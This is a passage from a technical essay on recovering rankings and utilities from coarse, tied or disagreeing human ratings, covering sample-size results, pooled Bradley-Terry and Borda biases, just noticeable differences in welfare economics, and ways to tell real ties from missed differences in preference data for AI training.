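Each user has only two cells, but combining the users' ratings produces four, in the order AB, C, DE, F. The combined ratings order 13 of the 15 pairs, while the middle user's ratings, the most informative of any single user's, order nine. A modeller who assumed one shared threshold at 0.5 would get only the cells ABC and DEF, and have to treat the lenient user's approval of C and the strict user's disapproval of D and E as errors.

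The mean ratings recover the finer order only because the users agree on it. If we replace the strict user with someone of the opposite taste, who approves only of A, the means become 0.33 for A, 0 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.67 for D, E and F. A now ranks above B and ties with C. The tie comes from averaging the ratings of the lenient user, who finds C better than A, and the newcomer, who finds A better than C, so it matches neither user's preference.

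A learner can check for this kind of disagreement by comparing the sets of items that users approve. When consistent users share an order, one of any two sets contains the other, as CDEF contains DEF and DEF contains F. If one user approves A but not F and another approves F but not A, then either they don't share an order or at least one rating is a mistake.

Mean ratings can also rank items wrongly when users agree on which items are better but rate different ones. If D is better than C, but only the lenient user rates C and only the strict user rates D, then C averages 1 and D averages 0. This problem is common in recommender systems because people choose what to rate. A model with separate thresholds for each user can account for it if each user has rated enough other items to show how strict they are.

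Even complete ratings from a large population are not enough to determine how far apart the items' values are. The share of users who approve an item equals the share whose thresholds lie below its value. If most thresholds are close to 0.5, items worth 0.45 and 0.55 will have very different approval rates, while items worth 0.8 and 0.9 may have almost the same rate.

### How many users a fine order requires

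*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) works out how many users a platform needs to turn coarse ratings into a fine ranking. It uses the model from the example, with many more items and users. Each of n items has a score between 0 and 1 that is the same for every user. Each user has one threshold, unknown to the platform, and approves exactly the items whose scores exceed it. Scores and thresholds are drawn independently at random, scores from one distribution and thresholds from another. Users arrive one at a time, the platform chooses which items to ask each of them about, and they answer without mistakes.

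Two items stay tied until a user arrives whose threshold lies between them. Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of users needed to separate all the items is infinite, however few items there are. The case of two items shows why. If scores and thresholds come from the same distribution, then after m users there are m + 2 random points, in an order that is equally likely to be any of the possible ones. The probability that the two items are next to each other, with no threshold between them, is 2/(m + 2). The expected number of users is the sum of these probabilities over every m from zero upwards:

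1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 2/5 + …

This sum grows without limit. Two users are enough half the time, but occasionally the items are so close that separating them takes a very large number of users, and these cases dominate the average. If the items were evenly spaced, the expected number of users would be about n log n, or roughly 460 for 100 items.

A ranking with a few mistakes is a more realistic goal. The same kind of counting shows that, among n items, m users leave an average of

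n(n − 1) / (n + m)

neighbouring pairs with no threshold between them. For 100 items, 100 users leave about 50 of the 99 neighbouring pairs tied, 1,000 users leave nine, and 10,000 leave one. A near-perfect ranking therefore takes about n² users. The returns diminish because most new thresholds fall in gaps that earlier users have already found.

Villemaud and colleagues prove a more general result using the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each item moves between two rankings. They take the largest distance between any two rankings that fit the ratings. When users greatly outnumber items and the two distributions match, this distance averages about 2n²/m for n items and m users. With 100 items and 10,000 users it is about 2, which is the distance produced by swapping two neighbouring items. With only as many users as items, the average is between one and two places per item,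 which may be good enough for many purposes.

Comparisons look far more efficient than ratings. Standard sorting methods need about n log n comparisons, or around 700 for 100 items. Getting a near-perfect order from ratings takes at least 10,000 of them, because each of the 10,000 users must answer at least once. A platform that knew the users' thresholds could skip those whose ratings would add nothing, but it has to question each user to learn the thresholds.

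I think this contrast overstates the advantage of comparisons if people's perception is also coarse. The calculation assumes that any user can order any two items, however close. Suppose people have a just noticeable difference of 0.05. With 100 items spread between 0 and 1, each item would tie with about ten others in a direct comparison. The learner might still recover the order of tied items by using comparisons with third options, but not with ordinary sorting. The advantage of comparisons is most secure where people can perceive differences that the rating scale hides.

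The number of users also depends on whether thresholds lie where the items are. Villemaud and colleagues show that a mismatch multiplies the error by

∫ f_X(y)² / f_Y(y) dy

where f_X is the density of the scores and f_Y the density of the thresholds. The factor equals 1 when the two are the same and exceeds 1 otherwise. It is the same integral that gave the probability of a mistake for one person with many thresholds, with a population's thresholds in place of an individual's.

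Suppose scores are uniform but only 10% of thresholds lie in the lower half of the scale. The factor is then 0.5/0.2 + 0.5/1.8, or about 2.8, so a given accuracy takes 2.8 times as many users. If no thresholds lay in the lower half, the items there would stay tied however many users were added. The opposite mismatch is milder. If all the items were in the upper half and thresholds were uniform, the factor would be 2, because half the users' thresholds wouldn't separate any items. A platform can sometimes shift the thresholds by changing the question. If most essays in a pile are good, asking whether an essay is excellent will separate more of them than asking whether it is adequate.

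Villemaud and colleagues designed an algorithm called threshold binary search to show that the platform needs few questions per user. It keeps the items in ordered bins, but the order within each bin is unknown. The platform asks each new user whether they approve of an item from the middle bin. If they do, their threshold lies in that bin or a lower one, and if they don't, it lies in that bin or a higher one. The platform repeats this until two neighbouring bins remain, asks further questions to find which contains the threshold, and then has the user rate everything in that bin.

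In the A-to-F example, the lenient and middle users produce the bins AB, C and DEF. When the strict user arrives, the platform asks about C and receives a thumbs down. C is alone in its bin, so the platform asks about D, E and F, and the answers separate F from D and E. The platform needs four questions instead of six to learn everything this user can reveal. With 100 items, the search through the bins takes at most about seven questions per user. Villemaud and colleagues estimate a total of roughly m log n questions when there are at least as many users as items, but they derive this by approximation, not formal proof.

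They also ran each of their simulations 1,000 times, with matching distributions and with a mild mismatch (a factor of 1.2). When the number of users grew as the square of the number of items, the ranking error reached the predicted limit at around 50 items. When the two numbers grew together, the error rose in proportion to the number of items but stayed somewhat below the theoretical estimate. The number of questions followed the predicted pattern in both settings, and the mismatch raised it only slightly. Because the simulated users followed the model exactly, these results confirm the mathematics but don't show how real people rate.

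Longer rating scales reduce the number of users needed. With k levels, each user has k − 1 thresholds, so the number needed falls by a factor of k − 1. If thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings require 10,000 users, five-star ratings require 2,500. This assumes that one person's thresholds are independent, although a lenient rater's four thresholds are probably all low.

Noise is a bigger problem because the search relies on every answer, so one mistake can send the platform to the wrong bin. Noise also makes each rating less informative. If two items differ by 0.01 and each user has one fixed threshold, a platform needs about 100 users on average before one of them separates the pair. If users applied a new random threshold to every item, about 5,000 would have to rate both items before the difference in approval was even as large as its standard error. Noise helps a learner when all users share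 the same thresholds, because fixed ratings would reveal only which bin each item is in, but it hurts when users' thresholds already differ.

### Pooling users who disagree

Developers who train AI systems usually fit one utility to everyone's comparisons. When people disagree about the order, the fitted utility may misstate the average utility of the population. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two groups. Suppose 70% of users value an option at 1 and 30% value it at −3, compared with an alternative that everyone values at 0. The option's average utility is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the alternative is better on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the majority choose the option 73% of the time and the minority 5% of the time. Overall, people choose it in

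0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6%

of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry utility fitted to this rate is +0.10, which gets the sign wrong. If the minority valued the option at −10, the average would fall to −2.3, but the fitted utility would still be positive, at +0.05. The minority already rejected the option almost every time, and they cannot reject it more often than always.

More generally, Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit weights each user by the average variance of their answers. For a single comparison, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options. It is 0.25 for someone who chooses each option half the time but only about 0.048 for someone who chooses one option 95% of the time, so people with firm preferences get less weight.

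Coarseness alone doesn't cause this error. If people agree on the order but some cannot tell two options apart and guess, their guesses pull the choice rate towards 50% but not past it. The fitted difference is therefore too small, but it has the right sign.

*The Sign Estimator* proposes fitting a utility that agrees with as many individual answers as possible, instead of one that matches the choice rates. If preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the option that most people choose also has the higher average utility, so this method recovers the right order. Without that symmetry, it can fail. In the example with two groups, the option with the lower average utility wins 52.6% of comparisons, so both methods wrongly rank it first.

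The sign estimator did better than standard fitting in a simulation that did not impose symmetry. Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and had a language model estimate how each would choose between pairs of chatbot responses. The sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average utility from about 12% of pairs to 8%, and reduced the angle between the estimated and true average utilities, treated as vectors, from 63° to 41°. The researchers also sorted users into groups with a separate utility for each. Two groups did better than a single pooled utility, but three or five did worse than two, possibly because each group had too little data. Giving each user a separate partition also risks leaving too little data to learn each one.

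Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, the pooled fit ranks options by Borda count rather than average utility. An option's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. This ranking can favour options that nobody likes much. In one of their examples, three equally common types of reader assign the following values to summaries.

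| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the other two because two of the three types prefer it in each pairing. The pooled fit therefore ranks it first.

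The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers include. In another example, raising the share of a third response in the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even though their average utilities stay the same. This problem remains even with unlimited comparisons.

To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of political groups from Pew Research Center surveys. In one survey, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The last of the four answers, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility, but the Borda count put the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 survey questions, including the top answer in 136 of them.

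Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the average ranking from anonymous comparisons. In the example with two groups, the population chooses the option 52.6% of the time, as would a population in which everyone values it at 0.10. The two populations produce the same data, but the average utility is negative in the first and positive in the second.

Linking answers from the same person helps show whether utilities differ between people. If everyone valued the option at 0.10, a person asked twice would choose it both times about 28% of the time, assuming the two answers are independent. In the divided population, this probability rises to 37% because the same people keep choosing it. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of answers to estimate how much utilities vary between people, and then correct the pooled fit. If every type of user answers every comparison,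 a consistent correction is possible, but training directly on comparisons then requires discarding every case in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues suggest that fitting a reward model to each type and averaging the results may be more practical.

This correction had a modest effect in an experiment that fine-tuned a language model on comparisons from three simulated types of user with different preferences about length. The pooled reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and the corrected one on 93.9%. For direct preference optimization, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

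Instead of averaging, Halpern and colleagues propose keeping a small set of reward functions, weighted so that the share scoring each response higher matches the share of people who favour it. They prove that on the order of 1/ε functions are enough for a mean squared error of ε, and that removing the most extreme ones need not do much damage. But they assume that no function scores two responses equally. If nobody could tell two responses apart and everyone guessed, half the functions would score one response higher and half the other, so people's shared inability to distinguish the responses would look like a disagreement about values.

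### Just noticeable differences as a common unit

To average people's utilities, a modeller needs a unit that means the same for each person. The Bradley-Terry model implicitly provides one, because a utility difference of about 1.1 gives a choice probability of 75% for every person. Psychologists typically define a just noticeable difference as one that a person detects 75% of the time, so averaging Bradley-Terry utilities amounts to counting just noticeable differences. A value of −10 means that a person almost always rejects the option, which may reflect strong feeling or just an easy judgment.

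The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed this unit in 1881. He took it as a first principle, which he did not think anyone could prove, that just perceivable increments of pleasure are equal for all persons. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) places the idea in his wider project of making utilitarianism an exact science based on psychophysics and evolutionary biology. Edgeworth's model gave each individual a capacity for pleasure. He accepted that this capacity might differ between people, and concluded that maximising total happiness need not lead to equality.

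Later economists derived the unit from other assumptions. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give each person i a utility u_i and a just noticeable difference δ_i, as in Luce's semiorders. They assume that society also has a threshold, δ₀. Under their main axiom, Consistency, society should prefer a change that affects only one person's goods exactly when that person does, and should have no preference when that person can't tell the difference.

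This axiom is stronger than it looks. If only Ann's goods change, society begins to notice an improvement exactly when Ann does, so a gain of δ for Ann must raise social value by δ₀. The same holds for Ben, whatever Ann's situation is. Adding such steps one at a time gives

social value = constant + δ₀ × (u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + u_n/δ_n)

Suppose Ann's just noticeable difference is 0.5 and Ben's is 2, each on their own scale. A policy that raises Ann's utility by 2 and lowers Ben's by 6 gives Ann four noticeable gains and Ben three noticeable losses, for a net gain of one step. The formula is exact only for whole steps. For fractions of a step, the axiom requires only that social value rise when anyone's utility does.

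Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson*, had reached the same sum in a different way. His axiom is that if at least half of the people prefer x to y, and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society. With two people, Ann and Ben, a noticeable gain for either therefore outweighs an unnoticeable loss for the other. At the boundary between noticeable and unnoticeable changes, one step for Ann must exactly balance one step for Ben. Ng (2024) explains that his "unweighted" sum and Argenziano and Gilboa's "weighted" one are the same in substance, because he measures everyone's utility in noticeable steps from the start, while they divide each person's utility by the size of that person's step at the end.

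Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom allows society to take a cent from someone who won't notice if somebody else noticeably benefits, which they find deceptive. Ng replies that such a transfer would also count as an improvement under the sum that both sides arrive at, once one counts all its side effects. He adds that his axiom does not support taking a cent from everybody to make one person rich, because it requires at least half of the people to be noticeably better off. He also points out that Consistency is compelling only if people care about nothing but their own private goods. Otherwise, a change to Ann's goods could matter to Ben through envy, altruism or pollution.

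Counting noticeable differences often fits moral intuition in everyday cases. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of reserved parking. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres, while other drivers hardly do, so the disabled driver should get the nearby space. An extra $100 likewise makes more noticeable differences to a poor person than to a rich one, which favours progressive taxation.

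But the rule gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. Argenziano and Gilboa consider dividing a fine wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur notices many differences between the wines and the layperson notices none, so the rule gives the fine wine to the connoisseur. This seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur developed a refined palate because they could afford to drink good wine.

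They reply that the example leaves out time, since the layperson could learn to appreciate the wine by drinking it. In their model, each person gets A × log(1 + w) noticeable steps from w bottles of fine wine, and A can grow with experience. Suppose there are two bottles in each of two periods. The connoisseur's A is always 1, and the layperson's starts at 0. Giving every bottle to the connoisseur yields 2.2 steps in total. If the layperson's A can rise as high as 3, sharing the bottles equally in both periods yields 2.7. If it can rise only to 1, giving everything to the connoisseur is still best. The reply depends on how much people can learn and doesn't help someone whose senses are permanently less acute.

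Ng defends summing utilities against the intuition that society should give extra weight to people who are badly off. He argues that this intuition is right about income, but that applying it to utility counts the same consideration twice, because an extra dollar already produces less utility for a rich person. This argument doesn't show that a person with sharper perception has a stronger moral claim. Argenziano and Gilboa say that making comparisons between people meaningful does not settle how much weight society should give each person.

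Rating thresholds are also a poor substitute for just noticeable differences, which is a practical problem for anyone fitting coarse utilities. In the A-to-F example, replacing A with F crosses one threshold for every user. If the strict user had answered on a five-star scale, the same replacement might have crossed four, and a modeller who counted thresholds would have given that user four times the weight just because the scale was different. Ng notes that market data are usually too crude to measure noticeable differences and that experiments may be necessary. Even careful experiments would have to account for adaptation. If people discriminate more finely within the range they are used to, someone who has recently tasted only good wines might get more weight in a decision about good wines than they would have before.

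## Collecting judgments that separate a real tie from a missed difference

When raters split evenly between two options, the options may be equally good, or one may be better in a way the raters didn't notice. Suppose a hundred people compare two fluent answers to a medical question, one of which recommends a dangerous dose. If nobody checks the dose, about fifty will choose each answer, as they would if the answers were equally good. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives the two answers nearly equal utilities, and a coarse utility puts them in the same cell.

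A learner can treat a missed difference as a tie if the utility is only used to predict ratings, but not if it is used to determine which option is better for people. A listener who can't hear the difference between two recordings loses nothing if a music service treats them as equal, but a patient who overlooks a dangerous dose is still harmed by it.

### Attention as a multiplier

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents the problem with a formula for the log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B:

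log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, determines how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default η is a tendency to choose one option regardless of its value, for example because it appears first. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which β is 1 and η is 0 for every pair. If η is 0 and Δ is 1, people choose the better option 88% of the time when β is 2 and 55% of the time when β is 0.2. If β and η are both 0, they choose at random however large Δ is.

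The motivation for the formula comes from rational inattention. In this theory, a person can make their choice depend on the evidence as closely as they like, but pays κ for each unit of information that the choice carries about the evidence. They maximise the expected value of the chosen option minus this cost. At the best trade-off, the value of an option, given the evidence, equals

κ × log(probability of choosing it given the evidence / average probability of choosing it)

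plus a term that is the same for both options. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A and dividing by κ gives log-odds of Δ/κ plus a constant. The attention multiplier is therefore 1/κ, and the constant reflects how often the person would choose A on average, before seeing the evidence. An obvious blunder is cheap to detect, so β is high. An error buried in a long calculation is expensive to detect, so β is low.

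Strictly, this derivation applies only to a choice based on particular evidence. Xing assumes that answers collected over many situations have the same form, and lets the default also cover influences such as the order and format of the options.

Choices alone cannot separate the difference in value, the multiplier and the default. If 55% of people choose A, the log-odds are 0.2. A might be better by 0.2 with a multiplier of 1, or better by 2 with a multiplier of 0.1. It might even be worse by 1, with a multiplier of 1 and a default of 1.2 in its favour. More answers would measure the 55% more precisely but wouldn't favour any of these explanations. Xing proves that for any number of options, and any values one proposes for them, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. If defaults are ruled out, any values that rank each pair as the majority does will still fit, given suitable multipliers.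 The learner then knows which option in a pair is better but not by how much, so it can't tell which options are close enough to share a cell.

Low attention also makes answers much less informative. When β × Δ is small, the share of people who choose the better option exceeds 50% by about βΔ/4. With n answers, the standard error of that share is about 1/(2√n). The two are equal when

n = 4 / (βΔ)²

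so halving the multiplier quadruples the number of answers needed. Xing proves a lower bound of the same form that applies to every method of analysis. To identify the better of two options that differ by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, a learner needs at least 4 answers if β is 1, at least 14 if it is 0.5, and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If β is 0, no number is enough.

A common rule for choosing which questions to ask can fail when people miss real differences. The rule favors pairs whose answers are expected to split close to evenly, because those answers are the most informative in the Bradley-Terry model. An algorithm that follows it may use all its questions on pairs that look even because nobody can see the difference.

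### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can make the Bradley-Terry model rank options wrongly even when most people choose the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. People easily see why B is better than C but struggle to see why A is better than either. The table uses multipliers from the version with log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, with equal numbers of answers for each pair.

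| Pair | Difference in value | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Choose the better option | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted utilities are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A. In a Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences between utilities, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. That sum is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, but A's observed lead over C is only 0.4. Fitting the model spreads this discrepancy of 2 over the three pairs. As a first approximation, A's lead over B and B's lead over C each shrink by 0.67, and A's lead over C grows by 0.67. A's lead over B becomes 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, which reverses their order. Collecting more answers doesn't correct this error and makes the learner more confident in the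 wrong ranking.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues, which selects the utility that agrees with the most individual answers, would rank these three options correctly. It would still fail where a default outweighs the difference in value and leads most people to choose the worse option.

Xing turns this discrepancy into a general test. A single set of utilities can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of options. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so the data fail the test. Data can pass this test and still yield the wrong utilities. If attention is the same for every pair and people consistently favour short answers, the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle, but the fitted utilities include that preference. With a multiplier of 0.5, a long answer that is better by 1 would lose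 most comparisons to a short one with a default of 0.8 in its favour.

### Evidence from votes and from a perceptual task

Xing applied the test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The options in this analysis are the models, so each win rate combines votes on many questions. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept the largest connected group of pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models.

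Any single set of utilities would leave at least 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone creates some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

This is good evidence that a single score per model is not exactly right, but the misfit is small. The best set of utilities loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, and perhaps only 0.0013 after a correction for noise. The evidence was weaker when each tie counted as half a vote for each model, since about 6% of simulations then matched the observed share.

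Cycles can also come from disagreement among voters who notice every difference. If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Conversely, a small misfit doesn't mean that voters rarely miss differences, because equally low attention on every pair creates no cycles.

In Xing's other dataset, the true difference is known because the experimenters set the angles. Twenty-five people made 31,854 comparisons between two rotated bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The gap between the bars ranged from zero to three steps. Participants' sensitivity, the equivalent of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, the least sensitive person would choose the better bar about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. By the square rule, detecting a small gap would take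 about 36 times as many answers from the least sensitive person as from the most sensitive.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but almost nothing (0.0001 bits) about the size of the gap. Response time carried more about the size, at 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. They also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. One extra second of looking at a bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step increase in the gap. This tendency resembles a default, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

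The spread in sensitivity is the most useful finding for anyone who pools raters' judgments, because it shows that raters can give very different answers about the same difference. But judging angles is simpler than judging essays or medical advice, and the experiment does not show how large the spread would be for those tasks.

### Allowing ties

Letting people answer "about the same" spares them from guessing, but a tie can be hard to interpret. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined about 160,000 votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, where 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Rating systems such as Elo treat a draw as evidence of equal strength and move the two models' ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues left the ratings unchanged after draws, predictions of later votes improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system.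 The average relative gain was between 0.5% and 3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no real difference.

Tang and colleagues then had a language model rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw.

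This is probably because two very different models can both name the capital of France correctly. Their answers are equally good, so the tie is real, but it is weak evidence of which model is better in general. A coarse utility should therefore treat the tie as a judgment of the two answers people saw rather than of the models.

A tie option mainly shows whether an even split comes from raters who see no difference or from two groups with opposite preferences. It still does not detect a missed difference, because raters who overlook the dangerous dose will sincerely report that the answers are about the same.

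Many training methods discard this information. *Direct preference optimization* and similar methods need a winner in each pair, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) removes every comparison that its model classifies as a tie. It does account for the difficulty of the comparisons when estimating each rater's reliability, so it does not penalise people who happened to receive ambiguous pairs.

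Asking a language model instead of people to identify ties is unlikely to work. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged the responses to be tied for only 4.25% of single-turn queries, even counting cases where both responses were poor.

### Marking every reasonable answer

A rater may think more than one answer is reasonable because the question is ambiguous or the option is a borderline case. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where the rater selects one answer, with response sets, where the rater marks every answer they consider reasonable.

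Suppose 20% of raters call a comment toxic in a forced choice and 80% call it not toxic. If none of the 80% would also accept "toxic", then 20% of raters find that answer reasonable. If 30% of the 80% would accept it, the total is 20% + 24% = 44%, and if half of them would, it is 20% + 40% = 60%. A platform that hides comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable would hide this one only in the last case. The forced choices are identical in all three cases and fit infinitely many response sets.

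Guerdan and colleagues studied how this affects the choice of an AI judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. They had each judge answer each item ten times in both formats, across 11 rating tasks covering properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. When the judges chose the negative answer in a forced choice, the probability that they would also accept the positive one varied widely, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries.

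The researchers selected the judge that agreed best with people under each of various measures, then tested these judges on deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property is. In the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which covers nine models, judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by agreement with response sets. Collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items was enough to estimate the relationship between them without a full set of new ratings, and the judges selected this way were almost as good.

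The human data in this evidence are partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets by assuming various probabilities that people would also accept the other answer, within the range they had measured in AI judges. They also held this probability constant within each task, although it is probably higher for borderline comments than for clear cases. The experiments show how much damage forced choices could do, but not how often people find several answers reasonable.

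Where possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and defining exactly when to use it. Response sets take more effort from raters, but they could help separate ties from incomparability. Alice, who had one standard for relaxing and another for exercise, might mark both "the first schedule is better" and "the second schedule is better", since each is true by one of her standards. Someone who could not feel the difference would mark only "about the same".

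### Recording response times

People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of online shoppers, who quickly skip a product that they clearly do not want. Researchers usually explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary at +a or −a. The boundary that it reaches first determines the choice. The model implies that

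- log-odds of choosing A = 2av
- average response time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. If we score a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average score is tanh(av). Dividing it by the average response time gives v/a. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets v equal to the difference in utility and a to ½, so this ratio is exactly twice the difference.

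Response time can therefore reveal that a rater is hasty. Suppose two raters both choose A 55% of the time, but the careful one has a boundary of 1 and a rate of 0.1, while the hasty one has a boundary of 0.2 and a rate of 0.5. The careful rater takes about 1 unit of time per decision and the hasty one about 0.04. The hasty rater sees a difference five times as large but does not wait for enough evidence to choose reliably.

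A careful rater who overlooks the dangerous dose is a harder case, because no evidence about the dose builds up. That leaves v close to zero, and the answers are slow and evenly split, just as in a real tie. Xing argues that response time lets a learner separate a near-tie from a large difference that raters failed to resolve. The experiment with rotated bars supports this only for differences that people can see, because the angle of both bars was always visible.

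Response times are also a weak signal, and other factors easily distort them. At 0.035 bits per answer, a learner would need at best about thirty answers to gain one bit about the size of a gap. When texts are long, much of the recorded time is spent reading and so depends on their length. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns preference strength from response times, also treats the relationship between the two as complex. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training objective designed to keep small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward.

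### Repeating ratings

Asking the same people again can separate guessing from disagreement, because people with firm preferences tend to repeat their choices.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how consistently people judge language models. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past questions, where one response in each pair drew on stored information about them. They could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again. They favoured the same response as before in 68% of cases, with 74% for pairs they had first rated "much better" and 59% for those they had rated "slightly better". The 59% figure is based on only 29 pairs and has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the gap may be partly chance.

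Because of these results, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" answer. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the small differences, which decide whether two options belong in the same cell.

Pooled answers can be far more stable than individual ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability was 0.966 for unlabeled advertisements and 0.975 for labeled ones. But stable estimates can still miss real differences, because if every rater overlooks the same flaw, both halves will contain the same false tie.

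### Choosing the number of scale points

A short scale can create ties even when a person has a preference, while a long one may only add noise. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, estimate how much information a rating carries about a preference, using people who rated the same item twice. They calculate how much information one rating gives about the other, which is a lower bound if the two ratings are related only through the person's preference.

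Using earlier data, Kluver and colleagues obtained lower bounds of 0.42 bits per rating for a two-point scale, 0.83 for a six-point scale and 0.81 for a ten-point scale. If thumbs up and thumbs down are equally common, 0.42 bits means that people repeat their rating about 86% of the time. If each person also has a fixed like or dislike, and each rating reports it with independent errors, then each rating is correct about 93% of the time and carries about 0.62 bits about that preference. The lower bound can therefore be well below the true value.

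Even allowing for this, a ten-point scale does not imply that the rater can reliably distinguish ten levels. Two equally common levels used without error would already convey 1 bit, and Miller's listeners conveyed about 2.5 bits about pitch.

The method depends on the person having the same preference both times and not repeating the first rating from memory. Memory makes the ratings look more informative than they are, and changes in taste make them look less informative.

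Longer scales also take more time. Kluver and colleagues estimate that ratings provide 0.108 bits of information per second on the two-point scale and 0.188 on the ten-point scale, which implies about 3.9 and 4.3 seconds per rating. The two-point scale saves less than half a second per rating but loses nearly half the information. These estimates combine data from two earlier studies. Kluver and colleagues proposed a controlled experiment with different scales but had not yet run it.

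One can test whether a longer scale exposes real differences by checking the ratings against an outside standard. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses in which GPT-4 preferred one, and had 12 AI judges rate each response separately. The table shows two of the judges, with the shares of ties and reversals calculated from the published agreement rates.

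| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Other response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

For Llama, the longer scale reduced ties by about 15 percentage points, and 11 of those points went to the preferred response, so the judge could detect a difference in many of the original ties. InternLM's ties broke about equally in both directions, as they would by chance, so the longer scale added only noise. Girrbach and colleagues also recovered differences without changing the scale, by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

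### Deciding whether to model a tie as one

A researcher who observes a tie can check the possible explanations in order of cost.

1. Ask for a direct comparison, with "about the same" as an option, in case the rating scale was too short to show the difference. Randomise the order of the options so that a preference for the first one cancels out.
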